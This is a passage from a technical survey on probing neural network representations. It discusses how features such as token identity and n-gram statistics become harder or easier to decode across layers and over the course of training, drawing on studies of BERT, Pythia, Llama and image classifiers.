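Vectors in the middle layers have more uses than those in the last layer, because later layers and the vectors of other tokens draw on them. For example, when an autoregressive model processes "The keys to the cabinet are", it needs the information that "keys" is plural to predict "are" after "cabinet". The vector for "keys" can hold this information in the middle layers, where the model can use it to compute the vector for "cabinet". At the last layer, no other token draws on the vector for "keys", and the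 model uses it only to predict the next word, "to". The plural hardly helps with that prediction, so a probe for grammatical number could fail on "keys" at the last layer even if the model handles agreement perfectly.

This explains how the last layer can drop a feature, but not why training would cause it to. Each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so a feature remains unless a later layer cancels it or swamps it with something larger. Either change can reduce the training loss when the feature disturbs the output scores or competes with more useful features for a limited number of dimensions. If training first makes a property decodable at most layers and only later fits the last layer closely to its output, the property would become easier and then harder to decode at the last layer. On this account, the drop should depend on the training objective, and properties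 that the objective requires should not show it.

### Probes under five training objectives

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn about*, provide data for testing both predictions. They trained BERT-style networks on the same text with five objectives, some of them linguistically meaningless. One was ordinary masked language modelling. In another, the network had to detect tokens that the researchers had shuffled within the text or replaced at random. The other three also hid tokens, but the network had to predict something simpler than the token itself: its first character, the remainder when the sum of its character codes is divided by 5 (which a person could hardly guess from context), or a label from 0 to 4 that the researchers had assigned at random.

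They then trained MLP probes on every layer for nine properties of a sentence, including its length, the tense of its main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, and whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words. The table shows how far accuracy fell from the second-last layer to the last, averaged over the nine properties.

| Training objective | Average drop, 12-layer network | Average drop, 8-layer network |
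|---|---|---|
| Hidden token | 3.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Shuffled or replaced tokens | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |
| First character of hidden token | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Character-code remainder | 0.3 points | gain of 1.6 points |
| Random label | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |

The size of the drop depends on the objective, perhaps on how much detail its output requires. At both network sizes, the drop is largest for masked language modelling, where a hidden token can be any item in the vocabulary. It is smaller for the first-character task, which has 29 possible answers, and smallest for the character-code task, which has five.

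Random labels also have five possible answers, yet the 8-layer network trained on them lost 3.0 points, possibly because random labels are unpredictable and the network does best by making the same prediction for every token. Any differences between tokens that reach the output scores only add error, so training would push the last layer to remove them. The drop was smaller in the 12-layer network, but Alajrami and Aletras trained that network with a learning rate one-twentieth of the rate for masked language modelling, so it may have changed less. At 8 layers, the two objectives had the same learning rate.

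The objective with shuffled and replaced tokens gives the best evidence that accuracy does not fall at the last layer for properties the objective requires. In both the 12-layer and the 8-layer network, accuracy rose at the last layer for only two of the nine properties: whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and whether a noun or verb had been replaced with another. Both are close to what the network had learned to detect. The gains in the 12-layer network were small (91.2% to 91.3% and 58.9% to 59.6%) and would mean little on their own. In the 8-layer network they were 2.5 and 0.6 points. Under masked language modelling, accuracy on the same two properties fell by 4.2 and 3.9 points in the 12-layer network.

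The probes used the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of each input. The four objectives with hidden tokens never involve a prediction at that position, so the last-layer vector there has no effect on the loss. Its contents are a side effect of weights trained for other positions, so the drops may differ for ordinary words.

Some of the decline happens before the last layer. In the 12-layer network trained on masked language modelling, accuracy on sentence length peaked at 96.0% at layer 2 and fell gradually, to 89.0% at layer 9 and 73.9% at layer 12. With random labels, it was still 93.6% at layer 12. Shallow networks may have no spare layers to specialize. In a 4-layer network trained on masked language modelling, the last layer raised accuracy on swapped words from 60.8% to 78.3%.

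Apart from random labels, the objectives differ much less at each network's best layer than at its last. Accuracy in decoding the subject's grammatical number peaked at 87.4% under masked language modelling and 89.1% under the character-code task, a gap of 1.7 points. At the last layer the scores were 82.3% and 88.2%, a gap of 5.9 points. Probing only the last layer would therefore greatly overstate the advantage of the character-code task. Alajrami and Aletras conclude from the best-layer results that the training text and the size of the model may matter more than the objective, and that models may mainly learn which words occur together. Despite its weaker last layer, masked language modelling gave better results after fine-tuning on the GLUE tasks, where the 12-layer network averaged 79.8 with that objective and 75.2 with character codes.

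### Transfer from intermediate layers

If the last layer is specialized for its own output, an earlier layer should often serve other tasks better. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layer by Layer* on 32 tasks that represent a whole text as a single vector, such as sorting texts into categories or grouping similar ones. They compared all layers of several trained models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

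Skean and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to autoregressive training, partly because of results from image models. They probed five image models for the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was highest at the intermediate layers of AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, but rose until the last layer in the other four models.

Those four results are weaker evidence about autoregression than they seem. ViT was trained on labelled images, so classification was close to its own objective. MAE reconstructs hidden patches with a separate decoder, so the loss is not computed at the last layer of the encoder, the part researchers usually probe. BEiT is harder to explain by specialization, because it predicts hidden patches much as BERT predicts hidden words and still showed no late drop. BERT is not autoregressive either, yet its intermediate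 layers beat its last one on the text tasks. The objective seems to matter, but dividing models into autoregressive and non-autoregressive does not fit all of these cases.

Image classifiers can show a much sharper split. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of tiny images. In VGG-19, a 19-layer network, a linear probe at layer 7 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. Through the tunnel, representations of images in the same category moved closer together and those of different categories moved farther apart, until the representations varied in only about as many directions as there were categories.

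This doesn't reduce accuracy on the original task, but it removes differences between images of the same category, which might be useful for another task. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes to recognize ten categories from a different dataset, accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and fell inside it. Tunnels were longer when the network had fewer categories to learn. They were shorter in ResNets, whose layers add their results to the vectors they receive, as transformer layers do. Masarczyk and colleagues suggest that these additive connections may be the reason.

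Tunnels turn out to depend heavily on the training data. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 image classifiers and tested each on eight other datasets. They measured how much of the best layer's accuracy was left at the second-last layer,

$$r = 100 \times \frac{\text{probe accuracy at the second-last layer}}{\text{probe accuracy at the best layer}}.$$

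Harun and colleagues count a tunnel as strong when $r$ is below 80% on average, which was true of 39 networks, and as absent when it is at least 95%, which was true of four. Training on randomly cropped and flipped images raised the average from 64% to 78%. More categories and higher resolution also raised $r$, while extra depth lowered it. An 11-layer network retained 89%, and a 17-layer network of the same type retained 69%. Among eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset, only the two versions of ResNet-50 had a tunnel, and it was weak. Harun and colleagues therefore propose that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and can take up the whole network.

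The two teams disagree about whether the tunnel is specific to its task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a network on five categories and then on five others, and swapped the tunnels from the two stages. Accuracy on the first task was 92.0% with the original tunnel and 92.5% with the later one, which suggests that the tunnel compresses whatever it receives. When Harun and colleagues repeated the swap with 50 categories per task, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 37.6% on small images and from 74.4% to 54.3% on larger ones, so the last layers of their networks had clearly adapted to particular categories. The earlier result may be due to the easier task, since a tunnel that can separate five categories can probably separate almost any five.

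*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that the best layer to probe in a pretrained transformer is earlier when the new data differ more from the pretraining data. The best layer can therefore vary between datasets even when the network's weights are fixed.

### Specialization during training

When the last layer of a finished network scores lower than the middle layers, it may have declined from an earlier peak or lagged from the start. Alajrami and Aletras probed only finished networks, as did Harun and colleagues, so their results are consistent with both explanations. The task scores of Skean and colleagues are too, because at the Pythia-410M checkpoints they examined, they measured the geometry of the representations rather than performance on the 32 tasks. The geometry changed most in the middle layers, while the earliest layers settled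 quickly.

In the image classifiers Masarczyk and colleagues studied, the tunnel formed almost immediately: the number of directions in which VGG-19's deeper layers varied fell sharply within the first 75 training steps and stayed low. The tunnel effect explains why late layers transfer badly, but it appears too early to explain why their probe scores would peak after tens of thousands of steps and then fall.

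The evidence that properties actually become harder to decode at the last layer comes mainly from XLM-R, with a smaller decline near ALBERT's output. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's entity-task experiment on Pythia-1.4B, the gap between the best layer and the last layer grew throughout pretraining, but it would also grow if the last layer improved more slowly than the others.

Properties that the output requires should remain decodable in the last layers. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports an example from the training of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual autoregressive model, using probes that identify the language of the input. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, accuracy was high at every layer. Later in training, the final layers still identified the language well, while the middle layers became less specific to any one language. The proposed explanation is that predicting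 the next token requires information about which language to continue in, whereas the middle layers can process several languages in a common form. An experimenter who probed only the last layer would therefore miss the decline in the middle layers.

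## How token identity is lost and rebuilt across layers

Token identity is the simplest property to follow through a network because it is the network's input. Layer 0 encodes it in full, so any later change comes from the layers after it. The training objective determines whether the last layer still has to encode it. An autoregressive model uses the last layer's vector at each position to predict the next token, while a masked language model uses it to predict the token at that same position.

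### One architecture under three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained transformers to translate, to predict the next token or to recover masked tokens. All three networks had the same training sentences, architecture and starting weights, so their differences come mainly from the objective. Each had six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. In the translation model, Voita and colleagues examined the encoder, which reads the source sentence before the decoder writes the translation. Their main results come from 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs, of which the two language models saw only the English side. The patterns were the same with English–French data, other amounts of data and other starting weights.

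Mutual information is very hard to estimate for vectors of 512 continuous numbers, so they approximated each vector by the cluster it fell into. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, recorded the vector for each occurrence at a given layer, and sorted these vectors into 10,000 clusters. They could then calculate the mutual information between cluster and input token by counting how often each pair occurred. If every cluster contained occurrences of only one token, knowing the cluster would identify the token. If a cluster contained "is", "are", "was" and "were" in equal numbers, someone who knew only the cluster would need 2 more bits of information to identify the token.

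In the next-token model, this quantity fell steadily from the first layer to the last. It also fell in the translation encoder, but much less. In the masked language model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

The next-token model has to turn a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one. Much of what distinguishes one token from another doesn't affect that prediction. Voita and colleagues found that the representations' mutual information with the input token fell through the layers while their mutual information with the next token rose.

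The translation encoder produces vectors for the decoder to use, rather than making predictions from them itself. The decoder requires information about which words the source sentence contained, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to remove it. The encoder also preserved each word's position in the sentence better than the two language models did, which makes sense because translation depends on word order too.

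The masked language model has to predict the original token at the position itself. During training, Voita and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens for prediction. They replaced 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. A visible token could therefore be the original or a random replacement, so the network has to use both the token and its context. According to Voita and colleagues, the lower layers build a more general representation of the word in its context, and the top layers turn this back into a specific token.

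Other measurements fit this description. Where a token had been replaced at random, information about the replacement decreased across the layers and information about the original token increased. The identity of neighbouring words became more important to a vector up to the second layer and less important after that. Detailed grammatical labels, which specify what a word can combine with, also became less important in the higher layers. So grammar and context become harder to decode in the same layers where token identity becomes easier to decode, even when the network is working properly.

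The mutual information estimates are rough, because there are 10 million possible pairs of token and cluster, twice the number of occurrences. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that making such estimates from limited samples is difficult, so they also checked the result without clusters. For each of 100 words, they mixed the vectors of 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 vectors of easily confused words and counted how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The resulting curves closely resembled the earlier ones.

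### How one position can regain information

The recovery in the masked language model does not violate the data-processing inequality, which applies to all of a layer's vectors together, because Voita and colleagues measured one position at a time.

Suppose the last word of "She poured tea" was equally likely to be "tea", "coffee", "milk" or "water", so that identifying it takes 2 bits of information. Suppose also that in the middle of the network, the vector for "tea" represents only a drink that someone poured, while the vector for "poured" has come to encode which drink it was. Near the top, the vector for "tea" can then regain that information from the vector for "poured".

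| Layer | Information at "tea" | Information in all three vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Middle | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Top | 2 bits | 2 bits |

In symbols, let $H^m$ be all the vectors at the middle layer, $h^m$ the vector for "tea" there, and $h^t$ its vector at the top. The network computes $h^t$ from the whole of $H^m$, so for the identity $T$ of the last word,

$$I(T; h^t) \le I(T; H^m).$$

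The top vector can contain information from anywhere in the middle layer, not only from $h^m$. But if no vector in that layer encoded which drink it was, the 2 bits would be lost and no later layer could restore them.

Context can also provide information about a token without having stored a copy of it. If the experimenter masks "tea", the vector at that position starts with no information about the hidden word, and the other words can only narrow it down to something one pours.

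Voita and colleagues conclude that the masked language model recovers token identity from other positions. Their measurements do not rule out a simpler explanation, that most of the information stayed in the vectors throughout. Clusters reflect the largest differences between vectors. If the lower layers add a lot of context to a vector, differences between words could become too small to affect the clusters, and the top layers could enlarge them again without using information from other positions. This is plausible because each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. Li and Subramani compared these running vectors with the outputs of attention, the operation that brings in information from other positions, in BERT and more recent autoregressive models. In the middle layers, probes for a word's lexeme had an accuracy of 0.6 to 0.9 on the running vectors,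 but only 0.2 to 0.4 on the attention outputs.

Autoregressive models have much less scope for recovery from other positions. In such a model, the vector for "tea" draws only on "She" and "poured", and the network computes the vectors for those words without access to "tea". They can help to identify the word only as far as they predict it. Once the preceding words $x_{<t}$ are given, their vectors are fixed, so the inequality applies to the single position as well:

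$$I(x_t;\, h_t^{\ell+1} \mid x_{<t}) \le I(x_t;\, h_t^{\ell} \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $h_t^\ell$ is its vector at layer $\ell$. At that position, information about "tea" that the preceding words do not provide therefore cannot increase from one layer to the next.

Later positions can still hold a copy. *Rep2Text* (2025) describes a system that reconstructs Wikipedia passages from only the last token's vector at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. A score for word overlap with the original was about 0.60 for 8-token passages and about 0.36 for 64-token passages. The system writes its reconstructions with a language model, so some of this overlap may be guesswork, but it suggests that one position can carry a fair amount of detail about the others.

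### Token identity in current language models

Recent measurements on much larger autoregressive models confirm that token identity becomes harder to decode after the early layers, but the results conflict on whether the decline is steady. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours. On ordinary text in Llama-2-7b, accuracy fell gradually through the layers for the current and previous tokens and rose for the next token, as in the next-token model from 2019.

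The decline was much sharper at the last token of a word or name that the model splits into several tokens. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything useful by itself. At the last piece, probes for both the current token and the ones before it lost accuracy within the first few layers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model is replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole word. The first and middle pieces of names showed a weaker drop, so a shortage of such tokens in the probes' training data is unlikely to explain the sharper drop at the last piece.

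Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure, but a linear probe cannot show that information is gone, and the injectivity theorem for autoregressive transformers implies that it is still there. The model has probably re-encoded the token as part of a larger unit.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a less regular pattern in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to compare the meanings of texts. Token identity was easy to decode in the earliest layers and hardest to decode in roughly the middle half of the network. It then became partly decodable again, but harder to decode near the output.

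In the autoregressive models, the inequality for a single position means that this late recovery can come only from clues added from the preceding words or from making information already at that position easier to decode. Another result from Rizwan and colleagues also suggests that the information survives the middle layers. They compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that shared most of its words but differed in meaning, for example by placing a parked motorcycle outside a building instead of inside. The models most often placed the sentences with shared words closer together than the paraphrases in the same middle layers where the token probes did worst. Exact wording therefore still affected the representations in the layers where a linear probe had the most trouble decoding it.

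Only one of the two sets of probes shows a recovery, possibly because the probes work differently. Feucht and colleagues' probe learns its own direction for every token. Rizwan and colleagues' probe transforms the vector and then compares it with the model's own input vectors for all the tokens. The transformation initially leaves the vector unchanged, and a weak penalty discourages large changes, so the probe may be biased towards layers whose vectors resemble the input vectors. The two teams also used different models, and neither ran the other's probe.

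*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also reports a dip in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, using short patterned sequences such as "cat dog dog cat". In those layers, probes became worse at identifying the last visible word and better at recognizing the pattern across different words. However, the study probed only what each layer added to the running vector. A layer that adds nothing about a word leaves the existing information in place, so the dip shows where the model processes patterns rather than where it loses words.

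In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined LLaDA-8B, a masked model that writes text by filling in masked positions over many steps. They applied the model's output stage to each layer and checked whether it predicted the token in the final text. Accuracy rose with depth for both masked and visible tokens. This is consistent with token identity being rebuilt in the upper layers, but it doesn't show whether identity had declined in the lower ones. The output stage is fitted to the last layer, so it could miss a token in an earlier layer that a separately trained probe would find easily. The test also used only ten mathematics problems.

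### Untrained networks and the order of reconstruction

Token identity also changes unusually during training, because an untrained network already preserves it well. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running state. They trained some on translation, language modelling and other tasks, and left others with random weights. An MLP probe then predicted a nearby word from the state at a given word, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The probe did better on the untrained networks than on any of the trained ones.

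The task concerns a neighbouring word, whereas Voita and colleagues followed the word at the position itself. They still connect the two results, arguing that nothing forces an untrained network to discard information about its input.

An untrained network preserves token identity because it assigns each word a random vector, and random vectors with many dimensions are almost always far apart. With 500 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between two of them is about $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.04$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Later layers apply the same random operations to every word, which tends to preserve these differences. Training makes exact words harder to tell apart by giving words with similar uses similar vectors and by devoting more of each vector to context.

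*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which describe each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In networks with random weights, the features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, and did not become less specific with depth. In the trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the token-specific features disappeared, so these features depend on each token having a consistent vector.

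High probe scores on untrained networks depend on plenty of labelled data. In Zhang and Bowman's tagging experiment, a probe on the first layer of an untrained LSTM identified parts of speech with 93.8% accuracy, only about three percentage points below the best trained network. With 1% of the labelled data, the score on the same layer fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% that comes from giving each word its most frequent tag, while the best trained network still reached 94.8%. Zhang and Bowman conclude that, given enough examples, the probe memorizes combinations of words and their tags. Measuring codelength reveals the same weakness without reducing the data. Voita and Titov found that it differed greatly between ELMo and a version with random weights above its word vectors.

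ALBERT's training history seems at first to contradict this. Chiang and colleagues gave ALBERT complete sentences at successive checkpoints and tested whether it could reproduce each token from its last-layer vector. ALBERT acquired this ability during training, first for function words such as determiners and prepositions, then for verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns. Among verb forms, the third person singular present ("walks") was the easiest and the present participle ("walking") the hardest. ALBERT learned to predict masked words in a similar order, but more slowly and less accurately. BERT also learned function words before content words.

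Frequency explains part of this order. ALBERT learned to reproduce the verb forms in order of how often they occur, and it learned to predict the 50th to 99th most common tokens sooner than rarer ones. But there was no clear difference between tokens ranked around 300 and those ranked around 1,550, so Chiang and colleagues conclude that part of speech also matters. Their curves plot each group's accuracy relative to its own final value, so they show when a group approached its final level, but not whether ALBERT ended up better at prepositions than at names.

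The apparent contradiction comes from how each study decoded the vectors. Zhang and Bowman fitted a new probe to each network, and such a probe can learn whatever code the random weights produce. Chiang and colleagues used ALBERT's own output stage, which is also random at the start of training and is not matched to that code. The last-layer vectors may have contained the information needed to identify proper nouns from the first training step, but in a form that the output stage could not yet use. Over the same period of training, a refitted probe's accuracy at identifying tokens could therefore fall from a high start while the accuracy of the model's own output rises from near zero.

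A fall in token identity alone is therefore poor evidence of damage. Zhang and Bowman's trained networks were worse than untrained ones at identifying neighbouring words but better at grammar, and *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that among 47 language models, those with less information about the current token and more about its local context tended to perform better. The same reasoning applies to the falling lexeme scores in OLMo-2 and Pythia, which were high almost from the start. It applies less well to semantic roles at ALBERT's layer 8, where the score rose steeply during training before it fell. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs the score at step 0, ideally with a codelength or a probe trained on few examples, so that words memorized by the probe are not mistaken for something the network has learned.

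## Simple statistics that models learn first and later abandon

A network has to learn token frequencies during training, unlike token identity, which is available from the start. A language model learns these frequencies very early, and for a while its predictions roughly match how often each token occurs, regardless of context. Soon its predictions resemble those of a table of word pairs, and later they depend on longer contexts. At each change, the predictions improve but agree less with those of the earlier, simpler predictor.

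These predictors are called n-gram models. A unigram model assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, regardless of context. A bigram model predicts the next token from only the preceding token, and a trigram model from the preceding two.

### A two-token example

Suppose a language has only two tokens, *a* and *b*. The next token is *a* with probability 0.9 after *a* and 0.3 after *b*. If *a* makes up a fraction $f$ of the text, then $f = 0.9f + 0.3(1-f)$, so $f = 0.75$. The unigram model therefore always assigns *a* probability 0.75.

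The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a language model's predictions $p$ are from the unigram predictions $q$, in bits:

$$D = \sum_{c} P(c) \sum_{v} p(v \mid c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v \mid c)}{q(v)},$$

where $c$ is the preceding token and $v$ the next one. An untrained model that gives both tokens a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.75) + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.25) \approx 0.21$ bits. Once the model has learned the frequencies, the divergence is 0. When it has also learned the pairs, the divergence is 0.10 bits after a and 0.64 bits after b. Since a is three times as common as b, the average is 0.24 bits.

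| What the model has learned | Loss | Divergence from unigram model | Divergence from bigram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Frequencies | 0.81 bits | 0 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Pairs | 0.57 bits | 0.24 bits | 0 bits |

The loss falls at both steps, so the language model improves by moving away from the unigram model. In the last column, the divergence from the bigram model falls by more than half before the language model has learned anything about pairs, because unigram frequencies approximate the pair statistics better than a uniform guess does. A falling divergence therefore doesn't prove that a model is learning the statistic it is being compared with.

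The model that has learned the pairs no longer predicts from frequency alone, but the frequency can still be calculated from what it has learned, as $0.3/(0.3+0.1) = 0.75$.

### Early experiments on text and images

Chang and Bergen (2021) found this sequence while comparing how children and language models learn words in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*. They trained two transformers, modelled on GPT-2 and BERT, and two LSTMs, one of which used context on both sides. They trained each model on books and Wikipedia articles for 1 million steps and examined about 200 of its checkpoints.

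The unigram stage was visible even for single words. An LSTM's predictions for "lollipop" moved towards the word's overall frequency. Because the word is rare, this made the predictions worse than an even guess across the whole vocabulary, so "lollipop" became harder to predict before it became easier.

Chang and Bergen also compared the models' predictions with those of unigram and bigram models on 16,000 sequences. In all four models, the divergence from unigrams fell and then rose. The divergence from bigrams fell at the same time, mostly because the two predictors overlap, as in the two-token example. But it kept falling after the models began to move away from unigrams, and rose only later. This continued fall is the evidence for a separate bigram stage. Such a stage is less surprising in an LSTM, which reads tokens in order, than in a transformer of this kind, which has to learn from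 scratch which positions are adjacent. Chang and Bergen therefore suggest that the sequence may be a natural consequence of learning to predict text.

Image classifiers also learn simple statistics first. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained copies of one network, with the same starting weights, separately on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of them. The crudest imitation preserved only the average image of each category and the way pixels vary together within it (the mean and covariance). The other two came from image generators and were more realistic. When tested on real photographs, the network trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 steps. The networks trained on the more realistic imitations matched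 it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

Refinetti and colleagues also worked out why a single artificial neuron learns in this order when it has to separate two classes. They wrote the effect of training on the neuron's weights $w$ as a series of terms. The first term drives the weights towards the difference between the class means, and the next takes into account the variation within each class:

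$$w \propto \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \text{then} \qquad w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class means and $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. Further terms depend on more complex statistics. In a simulation, the weights first aligned with the difference between the means and then turned towards the second solution.

These experiments show that simple statistics account for what a network learns at first, but they don't test whether it stops responding to them later. Belrose, Pope and colleagues reversed the design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They trained networks on real data and tested them on data with altered or simplified statistics. In one test, they edited CIFAR-10 photographs so that their means and covariances matched those of another category, then counted how often a network chose that category.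 After 1,024 training steps, one type of network did so for more than 40% of the edited images, compared with 10% expected by chance. By the end of training, networks had become less sensitive to these statistics, and their accuracy in these tests often fell below chance. The effect was small for simple datasets such as handwritten digits, where means and covariances are almost enough to produce a realistic image.

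For text, Belrose and colleagues prove that n-gram frequencies are the equivalent of means, covariances and higher-order statistics. They generated sequences from unigram and bigram models of Pythia's training data and measured how well Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters predicted them. The loss reached a low point between training steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The curves varied very little across random seeds. On trigram sequences, the loss plateaued at about the same time but did not rise.

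Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall in the loss to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the text the model is currently reading, rather than to a return to predicting by frequency. If so, the model should predict the later parts of a sequence better than the earlier parts. Pythia-12B did this at later checkpoints but not at the earliest ones, and for bigram sequences it began after step 8,000. The model could therefore have estimated the statistics afresh from each sequence, so its late success is weak evidence that it had retained what it learned about them early in training. In smaller models the loss rose again later in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that these models have less capacity to keep early n-gram features alongside more complex ones.

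### Agreement with longer n-grams

Statistics that involve longer contexts take longer to learn. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measures how much preceding text a model needs to predict a token nearly as well as it can with the full context. Models first learned the tokens that need little context. The average learning time rose steadily with the amount of context needed, up to tokens that need more than 256 preceding tokens.

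A model's predictions should therefore match those of a predictor for longer during training if that predictor uses longer contexts. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal et al., 2025) compared Pythia with a longest-match n-gram model. To predict the next token, the n-gram model finds the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that also occurs in the training data, and uses what followed it there. Given "the river flows into the", it looks for all five words, then for the last four if it doesn't find them, and so on.

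Li and colleagues compared how an n-gram model and five Pythia models, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, ranked answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. They calculated the rank correlation between the probabilities that the n-gram model and each Pythia model assigned to the answers. During training, the correlation rose to a peak and then leveled off or fell slightly. The peak came late in a phase when the Pythia models' representations spread out over more directions. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply at about the time the correlation stopped rising, which suggests that the Pythia models had begun to use information that the n-gram model does not capture.

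This decline is far weaker than the declines for unigrams and bigrams, partly because the longest-match model predicts better. As a language model improves, it will agree more with the longest-match model where that model is right. Rank correlation is also insensitive to confidence, since a model can make its predictions much more extreme without changing their order. The slight dips in some of Li and colleagues' correlation curves could be noise.

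### Grammar that gets worse before it gets better

A simple statistic that gives the wrong answer produces the opposite curve, in which accuracy falls while the model relies on the statistic and recovers when the model stops using it. *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found U-shaped curves of this kind for Chinese grammar. Its test has about 35,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, covering 118 types of contrast. A model is correct on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher average log-probability per token.

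They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three random seeds each, and saved 47 checkpoints per run, for a total of 705. For most constructions, accuracy barely changed over the first 100 million tokens and then climbed steeply. But for at least four of the 15 groups of constructions, it dipped slightly at around 100 million tokens before recovering. One of these four groups involves *ba*, a word that lets the object come before the verb.

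To find out why, Liu, Shen and colleagues followed one type of sentence pair in their 410-million-parameter model. The grammatical sentence means roughly "That man will do what?", and the ungrammatical one starts with "any man" instead. Over the first million tokens of training, the model came to assign a higher probability to the "any man" opening but showed no preference in the rest of the sentence, so its accuracy fell. Between 10 million and 100 million tokens, its preference for the opening reversed. At around 100 million tokens, it also began to favour the grammatical sentence in the words after the opening, and accuracy rose.

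Liu, Shen and colleagues suggest that models learn patterns within phrases before they learn how distant parts of a sentence depend on each other. This fits the move from short contexts to long ones, but the evidence comes from one type of pair in one size of model. The curves for whole groups of constructions average over all 15 runs, and a small dip in them could have several causes.

### Features aligned across checkpoints

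Crosscoders make it possible to follow these changes inside the network. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. A crosscoder approximates a token's activations at checkpoint $\theta$ as a sum of features,

$$\hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\theta} + b^{\theta}.$$

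The number $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ for token $x$. It is the same for every checkpoint, which aligns the features across training. The vector $d_i^{\theta}$ is the direction that represents the feature at one checkpoint, and $b^{\theta}$ is a constant. During the crosscoder's training, a penalty on the size of each contribution shrinks $d_i^{\theta}$ to nearly zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent, so the vector's length measures how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

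Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation by training a linear probe at each checkpoint to detect when a feature was active. Across checkpoints, the correlation between the probe's error and the vector's length averaged −0.87, so when a vector shrinks, the feature usually becomes harder to decode.

Most features followed one of two courses. Some were already present in the random network, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then gradually decayed. Others began to form around step 1,000, peaked at various later times, and mostly persisted. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a sequence from earlier in the text appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The features that generally fade are thus those that existed before training, much like the token identity that a random network preserves.

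Ge and colleagues also found that the models' divergence from unigram and bigram statistics fell to low values early in training. This result and the rise that Chang and Bergen observed can both hold, because the two measures differ. Ge and colleagues compared the overall distribution of the model's predictions with the overall distribution of tokens, while Chang and Bergen compared individual predictions. In the two-token example, a model that has learned the pairs gives token *a* an average probability of $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$, which is its frequency. A model can therefore match token frequencies on average without basing any single prediction on them.

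*Crosscoding Through Time* measures how much a feature matters to the model's behaviour by estimating how far removing it would shift the model's preference from the correct form of a verb to the incorrect one. It does this at three checkpoints, then divides the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum of all three. The table gives four examples from Pythia-1B.

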